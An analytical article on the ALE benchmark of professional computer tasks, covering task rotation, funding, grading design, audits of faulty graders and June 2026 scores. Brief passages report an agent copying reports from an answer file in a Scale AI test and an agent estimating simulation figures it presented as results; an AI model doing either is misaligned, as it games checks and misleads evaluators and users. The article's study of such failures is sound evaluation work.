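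The team's main defence against tuning is its plan to replace some public tasks with private ones every six months. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues said they expected people to train models on the current tasks, and argued that the gains would not carry over to the next batch. A lower score on the new batch would reveal this tuning, but only if the new tasks are no harder than the old ones.

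Rotation also has limits unrelated to difficulty. Tasks that rely on confidential data can't become public, so the replacements will come from work that people are free to share. Some tasks use material that has been public for years. One is to reconstruct Apple's 2024 financial statements from its published disclosures, and the correct figures may have been in a model's training data before the task existed.

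The private pool is not fully hidden from AI companies either. When the team runs a model through the online service of the company that makes it, the instructions and much of the file content go to that company's computers. Sun and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.7 this way on the full pool to check how well the public tasks represent it. The speakers in the June talk also said they share complete records of agents' runs with the laboratories, which use them to find out why their models fail. The speakers did not say whether those records include private tasks. If so, a laboratory could see some questions before they rotate into the public set.

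The leaderboard page describes a stronger safeguard, in which held-out private tasks determine the official scores. However, the scores on that page are for the public tasks, so this safeguard may not apply to them.

### Who wrote the tasks and who paid

The paper's abstract gives the number of experts as more than 250, but a later passage gives it as more than 300. Of the 15 members of the advisory committee, 13 work at universities or research institutes, five of them at Berkeley, and the other two work at the software companies HubSpot and nTop. Sun and colleagues nevertheless describe the committee as leading industry professionals and expert practitioners. About two-thirds of the 118 affiliations in the author list are universities, and two are high schools.

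The project's homepage displays the names of Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, Morgan Stanley and PIMCO. The author list includes five people from the four firms combined. The names are not evidence that the firms took part as institutions or had the tasks checked against their own practice.

People with academic addresses may still have practical experience. Medical schools employ practising doctors, and in many scientific fields university researchers are the professionals whose work the test should cover. The author list also includes several dozen independent contributors, some of whom may work in industry. The weakness is greater in fields such as banking and manufacturing, where university researchers seldom do the daily work.

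The rewards may have added to the academic tilt. Contributors whose tasks qualify become co-authors of the paper, which can help an academic career but is much less useful to a toolmaker or an accountant. The most valuable contributions can also earn money from a fund of more than $100,000.

The hardest public tasks seem to reflect this mix of contributors. At least four of the 38 are in computational materials science, such as calculating how silicon absorbs light. This work is valuable, but relatively few people do it for a living.

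The paper does not give the amounts contributed by its three funders, Snorkel AI, the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute and UniPat AI. Snorkel AI contributed through its Open Benchmarks Grants programme. It is more involved than funders usually are, because two of its employees, including co-founder Vincent Sunn Chen, are on the team that ran the project, and it hosts a leaderboard. Snorkel AI sells data and evaluation services to AI developers, so it benefits when a test like this gets attention, but it has no obvious reason to favour one agent over another. Approved outsiders can also rerun the public tasks with the same grading programs, so it would be hard to distort the scores unnoticed.

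Some contributors work for organisations whose products the team tested, including Google and the OpenClaw Foundation. Someone who wrote a task could help their employer prepare for it, but any advantage is probably small because hundreds of people contributed well over a thousand tasks.

### How well the tasks represent professional work

Sun and colleagues aim for "broad and representative industry coverage". Their taxonomy is good evidence of breadth, but representativeness is harder to achieve. Every task counts equally in the overall full-pass rate, whether its occupation has a million workers or a few thousand. The best agent's 24.0% in June is therefore a share of the public tasks, not an estimate of the share of professional work, or of wages, that an agent could take over.

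An analyst could in principle correct for this by weighting the subdomains and recalculating the score. Most subdomains are linked to federal occupation codes, and the government's employment and pay figures for those occupations could supply the weights. But the public set averages fewer than three tasks per subdomain, so one lucky pass or one faulty grading program could change a subdomain's result. The private pool would give a better but still rough estimate.

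The number of tasks also varies by domain. Transportation has so few in the public set that Sun and colleagues left it out when comparing agents' scores by domain.

The verifiability rule excludes some professional work. Calculating a lawyer's fees from a billing register is one of the public tasks, but advising a client whether to settle is excluded because two good lawyers might disagree and the outcome might not be known for years. A manager's decision about whom to promote has no reference output either. ALE also lacks simulated colleagues like those in TheAgentCompany, whom an agent could ask about an unclear request.

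These gaps probably make agents look more capable than they would be across a whole profession. ALE admits only work with a checkable answer, which is also the easiest work to train models on. The complexity rule has the opposite effect because it excludes the short, routine requests that fill much of an office day and that agents handle best. No one has measured which effect is larger, and the answer probably differs between professions such as accounting and film editing.

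## How an agent's work is run and graded

Each ALE task is a small computer program that sets up the job, gives it to the agent and grades the result from 0 to 1. Experts and engineers wrote the grading rules in advance, so a score is only as reliable as those rules.

### One run from start to finish

The program has three functions, or named blocks of code, which the testing software calls in a fixed order. Sun and colleagues name them load, start and evaluate:

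1. The load function describes the task. It supplies the written instruction, details such as file locations, and the type of machine the task needs.
2. The start function prepares the virtual machine. It copies the input files into place and opens the necessary software.
3. The evaluate function runs after the agent stops. It collects the agent's files, checks them and returns the grade.

The agent works between start and evaluate. The testing software gives it the instruction and the file details, but not the grading code.

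Each task has four folders. The agent can read the input folder but can't change it. The software folder holds the applications, and the agent may save its results only in the output folder. The reference folder holds the expert's finished work and is outside the agent's workspace. In the injection-moulding task, for example, the agent saves its results file in the output folder, and the grading code compares it with the figures in the reference folder.

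The reference has to stay hidden because an agent that finds the answers can pass without doing the work. *Who Grades the Graders?* (Shi, Sharma et al., 2026) describes an agent in one of Scale AI's own tests that copied its reports from the answer file. On the ALE team's machines, the agent cannot access the reference folder. Approved outsiders can download an archive of the inputs, software and references to run ALE on their own computers, and are then responsible for keeping the references away from the agent.

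Agents keep the tools from their own harness, and the team gives all of them the same 14 desktop tools. Five control the keyboard, six control the mouse, and the other three take a screenshot, get the cursor's position and wait for a set time. Some models, such as DeepSeek V4, can't process images, so a second model that can see the screen does the graphical work.

If an agent is still working after five hours, the harness stops it, and the grading code scores whatever is in the output folder. In the June 2026 results, 3.8% of runs reached this limit. The rate was 3.1% in the Near-Term tier, 3.2% in Full-Spectrum and 6.4% in Last-Exam, the hardest tier.

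The limit cannot explain the very low scores in the hardest tier. Even if every run that reached it had earned full credit, the tier's average full-pass rate would have risen by at most 6.4 percentage points. The tier's runs that ended before the limit had a mean score of only 7.0.

The limit may still have lowered some agents' scores slightly. OpenClaw reached it in 5.7% of its runs and Droid in 0.6%. Claude Code's mean score was 22.0 in the runs that were stopped and 40.1 in its other runs, although the stopped runs may have been on harder tasks. For Codex, the two means were nearly equal (35.1 and 36.8), perhaps because it had usually saved most of its work before it was stopped.

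An agent that leaves no output, or output in the wrong form, gets a zero. Most of the grading programs also return zero if a reference file is missing. This keeps a badly prepared run from inflating the score, but it makes the testers' mistake look like a failure by the agent.

For 88.5% of the openly available workflows, the grading code runs on the testers' own computer, so anyone with the saved files can check a grade, or regrade an old run with corrected code, without paying to run the agent again. For the other 11.5%, the code has to run on the virtual machine because it depends on software installed there, such as a commercial design program.

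### Seven kinds of comparison

A spreadsheet, a machine part and a piece of music need different checks. Sun and colleagues describe seven kinds of comparison, and most workflows use at least two of them.

| What the grader compares | Example task | How it checks the result |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | Find the secret text in a puzzle program | The answer must match exactly |
| Table | Turn a company's annual filing into a financial table | Each entry must fall within its own tolerance |
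| Geometry | Write the cutting path for a machined part | Code measures the distance between two surfaces |
| Appearance | Rebuild an existing game | An LLM judge compares screenshots |
| System state | Model a building's energy use | Code compares the state of the finished simulation |
| Free text | Summarise research on a company's shares | An LLM judge applies a list of criteria |
| Executable program | Build a data-processing pipeline | Code runs the pipeline on hidden tests |

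Some tasks have more than one right answer. In the June talk, Sun and colleagues described three ways to allow for this. For a numerical result, the expert can set an acceptable range, and any figure within it earns full credit. For a task with several separate correct answers, the grader can accept any answer on a list. For a design, the grader can test whether the result meets certain conditions, without comparing it to a single reference solution.

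Many different cutting paths can produce the same part, so the grader checks the shape of the finished part and whether the tool hit anything along the way.

Some tasks also give credit for intermediate steps. For instance, if the agent first has to download a particular file, the grader can check for that file and award partial credit even if every later step fails.

### From several checks to one grade

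The grading program then has to turn the separate results into a single number. It does this in one of four ways:

- It applies a gate and then a score. If the work fails a basic condition, the grade is zero, and otherwise the program measures quality.
- It adds up several measurements, each with a weight that the expert has chosen.
- It asks a list of yes-or-no questions and takes the share of favourable answers.
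- It pairs each file in a folder with its reference, grades every pair and takes the average.

The most common grading technique is the gate, a point where a grading program can return zero before it measures quality. A search of the code by Sun and colleagues suggests that the great majority of the programs have at least two.

In the machining workflow, the agent produces a cutting path with PowerMill, a commercial program for planning how a machine tool cuts metal. The grader first has PowerMill check whether the tool would collide with something or cut into material it should leave alone. If it would, the grade is zero. Otherwise, the grade is a weighted sum.

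If the path passes, the grader simulates the cut and compares the resulting part with the expert's at 10,000 points on the surface. It then calculates:

score = 0.70 × (share of the surface within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of the surface within 2.0 mm)

If 90% of the points lie within 0.3 mm of the reference and all of them lie within 2.0 mm, the score is 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 1.00 = 0.93. This high score does not count towards the full-pass rate. The table shows the scores for other results.

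| Simulated part | Within 0.3 mm | Within 2.0 mm | Collision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate nearly everywhere | 90% | 100% | No | 0.93 |
| The same part, but the tool collides | 90% | 100% | Yes | 0 |
| About 1 mm off everywhere | 0% | 100% | No | 0.30 |
| Within 0.3 mm everywhere | 100% | 100% | No | 1.00 |

The collision gate matches how a workshop would judge the path. A collision can break the tool or damage the machine, and an accurate shape in the simulation doesn't make up for that.

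The partial credit is harder to defend as a measure of useful work, because a part that is 1 mm off everywhere earns 0.30 even though most workshops would scrap it. The credit does help developers see whether an agent is improving.

The requirement for full credit is also very strict here. If only one of the 10,000 points were off by 0.5 mm, the formula would give 0.99993. Unless the program rounds the result, the agent would miss a full pass because of an error a customer might never notice.

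### A partial grade and a zero

Sun and colleagues describe in detail several runs by Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code. Two show how much the outcome depends on what a gate checks.

In the injection-moulding task, the gate rejects a results file that is missing, unreadable or empty. The grader then checks each figure from the simulation against the reference, allowing the 1% tolerance. If the figures are poor, the agent can still earn a small amount of credit for other project files.

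The agent opened the right project, worked on the settings and submitted a results file. However, it did not reliably take the figures from a completed simulation, and it estimated some of them itself. It scored 0.476. Sun and colleagues don't break this score down, but 10/21 rounds to 0.476, so the score would be consistent with 10 correct figures out of 21.

An engineer who learned that a colleague had estimated some of the figures in a simulation report would probably take a harsher view and rerun the simulation, because the report doesn't show which figures are real. The gate could not detect the estimates because it checked only that the file existed and contained numbers. Estimates off by more than 1% were marked wrong, but one that happened to fall within 1% would have earned full marks for that figure.

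The second run was an orchestral transcription. The agent received a recording and a brief that gave the title, the tempo and the 27 instruments. It had to deliver three files:

- a printable score as a PDF
- a MIDI file, which stores the notes and timing for each instrument as data
- a screenshot of the score in notation software

If any of the three is missing, the grade is zero. Otherwise, pitch and rhythm count for 30% each, dynamics (how loud or soft the music is) for 20%, and the choice of instruments and the page layout for 10% each.

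The agent found a matching project in the notation program Dorico and exported the MIDI file. Sun and colleagues could not confirm that the agent had produced the PDF or the screenshot, so the run scored zero and the grader never assessed the music.

Requiring the PDF is reasonable, since an orchestra can't play from a MIDI file. A client would have no use for the screenshot, though, which seems to be required mainly to show that the agent worked in notation software. An agent that delivered a perfect score and MIDI file but forgot the screenshot would also get zero.

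The two grades are a poor guide to which run was more useful. The moulding run received almost half marks for a report an engineer could not trust, while the transcription run received nothing for a file that might have been partly usable. This is a reason to be careful with the mean score, which averages such grades as if they measured the same thing.

The full-pass rate has a similar problem. Full credit is a fair standard for the moulding task, because the simulation software does the calculation and an engineer who applies the given settings correctly should get the reference figures. But two good musicians transcribing the same recording would probably disagree about some of the dynamics, and perhaps about a few notes in the inner parts. A professional could therefore fall short of full credit unless the grader allows a generous margin.

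### When a language model judges the work

Sun and colleagues searched ALE's openly available grading programs in June and found that code grades 93.2% of the workflows and an LLM judge grades 6.8%. Some accounts give the impression that no language model takes part in the grading. Snorkel AI, for example, says on its leaderboard page that the graders are "not LLM-as-a-judge", which is true of most tasks but not all.

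The true share may be slightly higher because the search covered only direct uses of the team's standard judging tools. Snorkel AI does not mention removing these workflows from the revised task set.

If the same share applies to the original 150 public tasks, an LLM judge helped grade about ten of them. Those ten could change an agent's full-pass rate by up to seven percentage points. In June, less than five points separated the best agent from the seventh-best, so these tasks could affect the ranking near the top.

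The team preferred grading with code to grading with a model for three reasons. Companies update their models, so the same work might get a different grade next year. A general question, such as whether the result looks right, is too vague to separate correct work from nearly correct work. Code is also cheap to rerun.

Experiments at Scale AI support the concern about consistency. Shi and colleagues gave their LLM judge three identical copies of one piece of work, and it returned scores of 0.0, 0.125 and 0.175. A grading program gave all three copies the same score. In another experiment, a financial memo known to be perfect scored only 0.5 because the software that prepared it for the judge had left out the charts. With the charts included, the score rose to 0.98.

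ALE uses an LLM judge mainly for work that people assess by eye or ear, such as rendered scenes, textures, animations and music projects. The task's author writes a set of narrow questions based on the software involved and the mistakes that agents made in trial runs. The judge answers each question, usually by comparing the agent's image with a reference image, and ordinary code computes the overall grade from the answers. The team records the judge model and the exact question.

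In one task, the agent has to restore the missing part of a 3D object. The judge answers questions such as this one:

> "Is the missing geometry restored well enough to pass?"

Separate questions cover the position of the part, the object as a whole and the surface material. This makes it easier to see why an agent lost marks, but the judge still has to decide what "well enough" means. Some questions are much more concrete. In the task to rebuild a game in RPG Maker XP, the judge has to look for a particular symbol in the corner of the game window.

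Some questions are also about how the agent did the work. In a sound-design task, the judge must first see a screenshot of music software with signs of real use, such as several tracks with notes in them. This requirement is an exception to ALE's general rule that agents can choose how to do a task. An agent that produced exactly the right sound with its own code, without ever opening a music program, would apparently get zero.

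Without such gates, an agent might earn marks for a placeholder file or an unrelated picture. But the gates also measure whether the agent followed the usual professional method, which is separate from whether the client got the right sound.

### How strict grading can go wrong

Gates exist mainly because an average can hide a serious mistake. Shi and colleagues showed this with 603 grading programs that AI models had written for office tasks. Every program gave the correct reference work full marks, which is the usual test of a grader. The researchers then changed the most important number in each finished document from 38 tasks.

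None of the 38 grading programs failed the altered document, and 25 gave it full marks. The other 13 deducted only 0.4% to 10.7% for the error, because the wrong number was one item among many. Shi and colleagues recommend failing any document that gets an essential fact wrong and giving partial credit for everything else.

This experiment used Scale AI's own tasks, so it gives no error rate for ALE. It does show that a grader that accepts perfect work can still miss a ruinous mistake. ALE's expert committee reviews how each task is graded, but Sun and colleagues do not describe routinely damaging a correct answer to check that the grade falls.

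Gates can also fail good work. Shi and colleagues give an example from OSWorld 2.0, a test of office tasks on a computer, in which the agent has to arrange a meeting by email and calendar. If it succeeds by a slightly different route, or gets the time slightly wrong, it scores the same zero as an agent that did nothing.

The reference answer may also be wrong. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), which introduces a test for electrical engineering, describes a task to locate a fault in a power network. Three agents named the same section of the network, and the sensor readings and customer complaints both supported their answer. The grader's expected answer was a different section, which contradicted the readings. The test's checks had missed the mistake because the program that produced the reference answer shared its code with the grader.

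ALE is partly protected against this because most of its references come from projects that experts had already completed. But an expert's answer can also be disputable. In the chest X-ray task, the hidden reference supports only one of the two readers' boxes. The task exists because trained readers disagree about such images, so a competent radiologist might sometimes choose the other box.

### What an independent audit found

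*Veritas* (2026) reports the most direct evidence about ALE's graders. Its researchers audited the grading programs of 82 tasks and ran them on test answers. In 27 of those tasks, the program accepted a wrong answer or rejected a correct one.

The audit produced 158 findings in all, including some that the researchers had not confirmed by running the program. They classed 91 of the findings as making the grader too lenient and 29 as making it too strict. The examples include:

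- In a task to identify which genes are more or less active, the grader does not penalise an agent for listing genes that don't belong.
- In an option-pricing task, the agent has to work out when the holder should exercise the option, but the grader never checks that part.
- In a physics simulation, the grader does not test whether the result obeys any of the physical laws involved.
- One grader gives zero to standard commands for SLURM, a program that schedules jobs on shared computers.

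The first three would let a flawed answer through, and the last would fail a correct one.

*Veritas* tested the graders with prepared answers rather than the agents' own work, so its findings don't show that a third of ALE's published scores are wrong. A lenient grader gives a wrong score only if the agent makes the mistake that the grader overlooks, and a strict one only if the agent writes a correct answer in an unexpected form. Experts would have to review the agents' work to find out how many scores were wrong.

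The researchers also audited other tests and found that graders accepted damaged work in 6 of 66 tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 and 3 of 70 tasks in a related science test. ALE's error rate is much higher, but it also counts graders that rejected correct answers, so the rates are not directly comparable. ALE also covers many more kinds of work, and each kind needs its own grading program, which creates more chances for mistakes.

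Other tests have had serious problems too. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) describes how researchers repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in a well-known programming test. Some of these tasks had instructions that revealed part of the solution, while others were graded on requirements that weren't in the instructions.

*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) comes closer to measuring the effect on scores. It reviewed 150 runs that five other benchmarks had marked as failures and concluded that 23 of the verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 cases the grader had rejected acceptable work, and in the other 7 the task was broken.

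Codex with GPT-5.5 failed to get full credit on 76% of ALE's public tasks in June. If 15.3% of those failures were grading errors, correcting them would raise its full-pass rate from 24.0% to about 36%. The real correction is probably smaller. ALE's tasks are harder than most in the five benchmarks, so more of the failures are likely to be genuine. Lenient graders would also have passed some work that should have failed, which lowers the true rate.

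*Veritas* found about three times as many faults that made grading too lenient as faults that made it too strict, so ALE's scores may not be too low overall. I would treat any single full-pass rate as uncertain by at least several points in either direction. Comparisons between agents are somewhat more reliable because the same graders score every agent, but one agent may be more likely than another to write its answers in the form a strict grader expects.

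Grader faults that cause correct work to be rejected will matter more as agents improve. When an agent fails three-quarters of the tasks, most of its failures probably come from its own mistakes. If an agent could do nearly all of the work, faulty graders might cause a large share of its remaining failures, and they would keep even a perfect agent from scoring 100%.

The power-systems researchers found their faulty reference by looking for tasks on which several agents agreed with each other but not with the grader. The ALE team could do the same, since it already publishes each agent's score on every public task. The hardest tier would be a good place to start, because almost no agent has earned full credit there and the score alone cannot show whether a task is too hard or its grader is broken.

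## The first scores, June 2026

Sun and colleagues tested about 30 agents for their June 2026 results. Every score in their main table comes from the 152 public tasks, not the full set of 1,490. The best agent, Codex with GPT-5.5, scored 24.0%, or 36.5 tasks averaged over repeated runs. In July, Berkeley RDI announced a score of 30.6% for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and called the 152 tasks the "ALE-V1 overall split".

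### Three tiers of difficulty

Running a leading agent on one task costs $3 to $10 on average, by the team's estimate, and takes anything from tens of minutes to hours. The team sorted the public tasks into three tiers so that testers with a small budget could run only some of them:

- Near-Term has 67 tasks that leading agents could already partly complete. The team recommends it for frequent testing.
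- Full-Spectrum has 55 tasks, one for each subdomain.
- Last-Exam has the 38 hardest tasks. The team suggests saving it for major new systems.

The tiers overlap slightly, so their sizes add up to more than 152.

Some of the work in Last-Exam sounds fairly ordinary. The tasks include the annual filing, the circuit board and the injection-moulding simulation, as well as a consistency check on merger documents and a spacecraft trajectory. On average, agents earned the most partial credit for rebuilding a tabletop scene in the 3D program Blender. They did worst on tasks such as turning 2D drawings into a 3D model of a building.

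Sun and colleagues describe the first and last tiers by agents' performance. Agents can partly do the work in the first tier, Near-Term, while most agents complete none of the work in the last, Last-Exam. Scores near zero in Last-Exam are therefore partly a result of how the tasks were sorted. They show that experts could find dozens of checkable computer tasks that no agent did reliably in June, but not how common such tasks are in working life.

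### Scores by tier

The table gives the full-pass rate for some of the strongest and weakest agents, with the mean score in brackets.

| Agent | Near-Term (67 tasks) | Full-Spectrum (55 tasks) | Last-Exam (38 tasks) | All 152 tasks, full-pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 38.1% (64.7) | 22.7% (36.0) | 0.0% (11.2) | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | 32.8% (67.4) | 23.6% (41.1) | 2.6% (12.8) | 23.0% |
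| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | 34.3% (63.4) | 20.9% (34.1) | 0.0% (5.2) | 22.0% |
| GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw | 35.8% (65.7) | 18.2% (32.1) | 0.0% (10.9) | 21.1% |
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | 34.3% (61.1) | 18.2% (30.8) | 0.0% (8.8) | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Cursor | 29.9% (61.2) | 20.0% (37.6) | 2.6% (11.4) | 20.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | 26.9% (60.2) | 10.9% (27.5) | 0.0% (5.2) | 15.8% |
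| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 20.9% (54.3) | 12.7% (29.1) | 0.0% (10.0) | 13.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in OpenClaw | 19.9% (43.8) | 10.9% (23.8) | 0.0% (2.5) | 12.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 in OpenClaw | 15.7% (35.1) | 6.4% (18.2) | 0.0% (1.6) | 9.2% |
| Grok 4.3 in OpenClaw | 6.7% (24.4) | 3.6% (12.9) | 0.0% (2.3) | 4.3% |

The overall figure depends heavily on the mix of tiers. A quarter of the public tasks are in Last-Exam, where Codex completed nothing. Without those tasks, its completion rate would be 32% (36.5 of 114). Full-Spectrum is a better guide to breadth because it gives each subdomain equal weight. The two leading agents completed 22.7% and 23.6% of it, close to their overall rates.

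Combining the two measures gives Codex an average grade of about 0.43 on the Near-Term tasks it did not fully complete, so it had often done a good part of the job. The figure for Full-Spectrum is only 0.17, so a slightly more lenient grader would still have failed most of the unsuccessful attempts in that tier.

The agents' ranking depends on the measure. The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%* gives the overall mean scores of the top three as 42.8 for Codex, 45.8 for ALE-Claw and 40.5 for Claude Code with Fable 5. By mean score, ALE-Claw is first, and Opus 4.7 in Cursor, with 41.8, moves ahead of Fable 5. Fable 5 ranks lower on this measure mainly because of the hardest tier, where its mean score was half that of Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, although Fable 5 completed far more tasks overall.

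GPT-5.4 in Codex had a mean score of exactly 0.0 in Last-Exam, so it earned no partial credit on any of the 38 tasks. This looks more like a technical fault than a lack of ability, because the same model scored 7.3 there in OpenClaw, and even Grok 4.3 scored 2.3. If something in the setup stopped GPT-5.4 from delivering files, its overall full-pass rate of 7.2% in Codex is probably too low as well.

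### Scores by field and on the command line

Sun and colleagues also compared the mean scores of GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 in each domain, averaged across the harnesses they used with each model. The two models had similar strengths. Both did best in computational mathematics and in agriculture and the environment, with means of roughly 55 to 85. Business and legal work came next, at about 50 to 55. Education was lowest, at under 25.

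These figures are rough because the public set has only about 12 tasks per domain on average, so one task can move a typical domain's mean by as much as eight points. But separate companies trained the two models, so their agreement suggests that the differences between domains come at least partly from the tasks, or from what AI companies in general train their models to do.

In the June talk, Sun and colleagues described even lower scores on an example that combined three manufacturing jobs: turning a blueprint into a 3D model, simulating the moulding of a plastic phone shell, and writing the cutting path. They said no agent had scored above 10% on those tasks or fully completed one. The 10% must be an average or refer to particular cases, since Opus 4.7 scored 0.476 on the public injection-moulding task.

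The team reported separate results for the 105 command-line tasks, which all run on the Linux operating system. This let them include harnesses that work only through typed commands. They ran one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, in five harnesses:

| Harness | Full-pass rate on the 105 tasks | Model fees |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 16.7% | $155 |
| ForgeCode | 13.3% | $103 |
| Hermes | 13.2% | $474 |
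| Terminus | 11.9% | $278 |
| OpenHands | 9.0% | $176 |

Claude Code completed nearly twice as many tasks as OpenHands with the same model. The gap was 7.7 points, compared with 4.9 points between the best and worst harnesses for GPT-5.5 on the full public set. A weak harness can therefore cut an agent's score almost in half, even if the choice among good ones matters less.

### One task in 38

In the Last-Exam results, four agents each completed one of the 38 tasks, a score of 2.6%. They were GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw, Cursor and Droid, and Opus 4.7 in Cursor. Every other agent in the table completed none. The four may have completed the same task or different ones, so the number of tasks that no agent completed is between 34 and 37.

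The average full-pass rate in the hardest tier is below 1%, according to the paper. Of the 16 main agents included in the average, four completed one task each and 12 completed none, which puts the average at about 0.7%.

With only 38 tasks, a difference between 0.0% and 2.6% is no reason to prefer one agent to another. An agent that could complete one in every 20 tasks of this kind would still have about a 14% chance of completing none of the 38. Codex's true success rate could therefore be several percent despite its score of zero, but it is almost certainly not as high as 25%.

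The mean scores are more informative here because they range from 0.0 to 12.8. The strongest agents seem to have got partway through a few of these tasks, while the weaker ones apparently produced almost nothing that earned credit.

### Why early reports have different figures

Some early reports put the best agent's score at 26.2% and the average in the hardest tier at 2.6%. Later versions of the paper give 24.0% and below 1%. The reason for the change is not clear.

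The first version is dated 5 June 2026. The later results include Fable 5, Opus 4.8, Composer 2.5 and Qwen3.7 Max, whose announcements the team consulted on 11 June. None of the four models completed a task in the Last-Exam tier, so including them would lower any average for it.

The best agent's score fell, and new models cannot explain the drop. On 152 tasks, its earlier score of 26.2% is about 40 completed tasks, three or four more than the 36.5 in the later table. Repeated runs could easily produce a change of that size, because an agent that passed a few tasks by luck the first time would fail some of them later. A corrected grading program or a small change in the task list could also produce it.

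The earlier 2.6% is harder to interpret. If it is an average, the agents completed one Last-Exam task each on average, but only four of the 16 did so in the later table. Either the early results were better, or someone mistook the best agent's score for the average. The later paper's introduction still puts Codex at "under 10%" on the hardest tier. Codex scored 0.0% there, so the phrase may be left over from a version in which it had completed at least one of those tasks.

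Articles may give either 26.2% or 24.0% for GPT-5.5-era agents in June. The difference does not mean that the agent got worse or the test got harder. The later figure is the better one to use because it includes the repeated runs.

### The only run on the full pool

Sun and colleagues ran only one agent, Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, on the full pool of tasks, probably because of the cost. Its fees were about $7 per task in Near-Term and $12 per task across the public set. At those rates, running it on the 1,167 finished tasks would cost roughly $9,000 to $14,000.

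The agent had a higher full-pass rate on the full pool than on the public set. The public set contains all 38 Last-Exam tasks, which make up a quarter of that set but only about 3% of the finished tasks. The private pool has a larger share of Near-Term tasks. Codex would therefore probably score above 24.0% on the full pool, although no one has tested this.

The team then compared the agent's full-pass rate on the public tasks in each domain with its rate on the full pool, and found a correlation of 0.89. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of rates rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relation. The team concludes that the public tasks are representative of the full pool.

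The conclusion holds in the sense that if Opus 4.7 does badly at the public tasks in a domain, it will usually do badly at the private ones too. But the correlation doesn't depend on the level of the scores, so it would still be 0.89 if the agent had scored exactly twice as high in every domain of the full pool. A public score therefore can't simply stand in for a score on all the tasks, and here the two are known to differ.

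The correlation of 0.89 is also based on only 13 domains, so the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.67 to 0.97. If the full pool includes the public tasks, as its name suggests, the same results appear on both sides of the comparison, which raises the correlation a little.

More importantly, the team can't tell from one agent's results whether the ranking of agents would stay the same on the private tasks. GPT-5.5 and Fable 5, for example, might swap places. To check, the team would have to run several agents on the private pool, or at least on a random sample of it. Running a sample of 300 private tasks would cost about as much as two runs of the public set and would give much better evidence than the correlation does.

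The entire hardest tier, Last-Exam, is public, which will also make later high scores harder to check. If an agent completes half of its tasks, the natural check is to test the agent on similar tasks that no developer has seen. The private pool has no Last-Exam tasks, so the team would need to collect new ones or find private tasks that are equally hard.

### How far chance could change the ranking

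The 152 tasks are a small sample of the professional work that the team could have included. Another 152 tasks of the same kind would have given a somewhat different score. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, which for a full-pass rate p on n tasks is:

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n) = √(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 152) ≈ 0.035

Codex's 24.0% therefore has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. With the usual margin of two standard errors either way, its rate on similar tasks could be between about 17% and 31%.

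Codex with GPT-5.5 led Claude Code with Fable 5 by two points, or three tasks. If the two results were independent, the standard error of the difference would be nearly five points, more than twice the lead. They are not quite independent, because both agents attempted the same tasks. This makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not enough to show that Codex was better. Even if the agents' results had differed on only three tasks, and Codex had passed all three, the evidence would be weak, because three tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in four. Their results probably differed on many more than three tasks, which makes the evidence weaker still.

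The same reasoning applies to the rest of the top seven main agents, which are all within five points of Codex. But Codex's lead of almost 11 points over Opus 4.7 in Claude Code is well beyond what chance would usually produce, and its lead of almost 20 points over Grok 4.3 is almost certainly not due to chance.

The top score in a table of 30 agents also tends to be too high, because when many agents have similar ability, the one in first place is likely to have had some luck. Its score will often drop a little in a new test.

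Other benchmarks report their margins of error. Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026) reports results from a software engineering test in the same month. Fable 5 scored 65.5%, plus or minus 6.2 points, and GPT-5.5 scored 40.8%, plus or minus 6.5. That lead of almost 25 points is clear even with such wide margins. ALE's margins are about the same size, but its leading agents' scores are much closer together. Despite its large advantage in programming, Fable 5 did not lead on ALE, which covers a wider range of work.

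Sun and colleagues report the standard deviation for the agents they ran three times, which describes how far the results of separate runs typically lie from their average. For Codex with GPT-5.5, the standard deviation of the mean score was two points in Near-Term, three in Full-Spectrum and two in Last-Exam. It was one or two points for most other agents with repeated runs, but five for OpenHands on the easiest command-line tasks.

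These small figures measure how much the mean score varies when the same agent repeats the same tasks. They don't include the uncertainty from using only 152 tasks. The full-pass rate usually varies more than the mean score. If an agent scores 0.98 on a task in one run and 1 in the next, its mean score hardly changes, but it gains a full pass. The table has no such figure for ALE-Claw with GPT-5.5, and has one for Fable 5 only in Full-Spectrum, so there is less evidence for the second and third places than for the first.

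The table is an even weaker guide to which model is best, because the team did not test Fable 5 in the other harnesses. Opus 4.7 did much better in Cursor than in Claude Code. With a similar gain, Fable 5 might have taken first place in Cursor. The results do support a comparison within Claude Code, where Fable 5 completed 22.0% of tasks, Opus 4.8 15.8% and Opus 4.7 13.2%. Fable 5 is probably a real improvement over Opus 4.7, but the two Opus models differ by only four tasks.

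### What the runs cost

The paper's cost figures are the fees AI companies charge for using their models, priced per token, a unit of text about the length of a short word. The table shows the totals for seven agents across the three tiers. The last column is each agent's total divided by the number of tasks it fully completed, so it includes the money spent on failures.

| Agent | Model fees | Running time | Full-pass rate | Fees per completed task |
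|---|---|---|---|---|
| Composer 2.5 in Cursor | $87 | 260 hours | 20.4% | about $3 |
| GPT-5.5 in Cursor | $180 | 91 hours | 20.7% | about $6 |
| GPT-5.5 in ALE-Claw | $326 | 51 hours | 23.0% | about $9 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | $570 | 390 hours | 24.0% | about $16 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in ALE-Claw | $1,164 | 91 hours | 18.4% | about $42 |
| Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code | $2,402 | 213 hours | 22.0% | about $72 |
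| Gemini 3.1 Pro in OpenClaw | $3,133 | 187 hours | 14.1% | about $146 |

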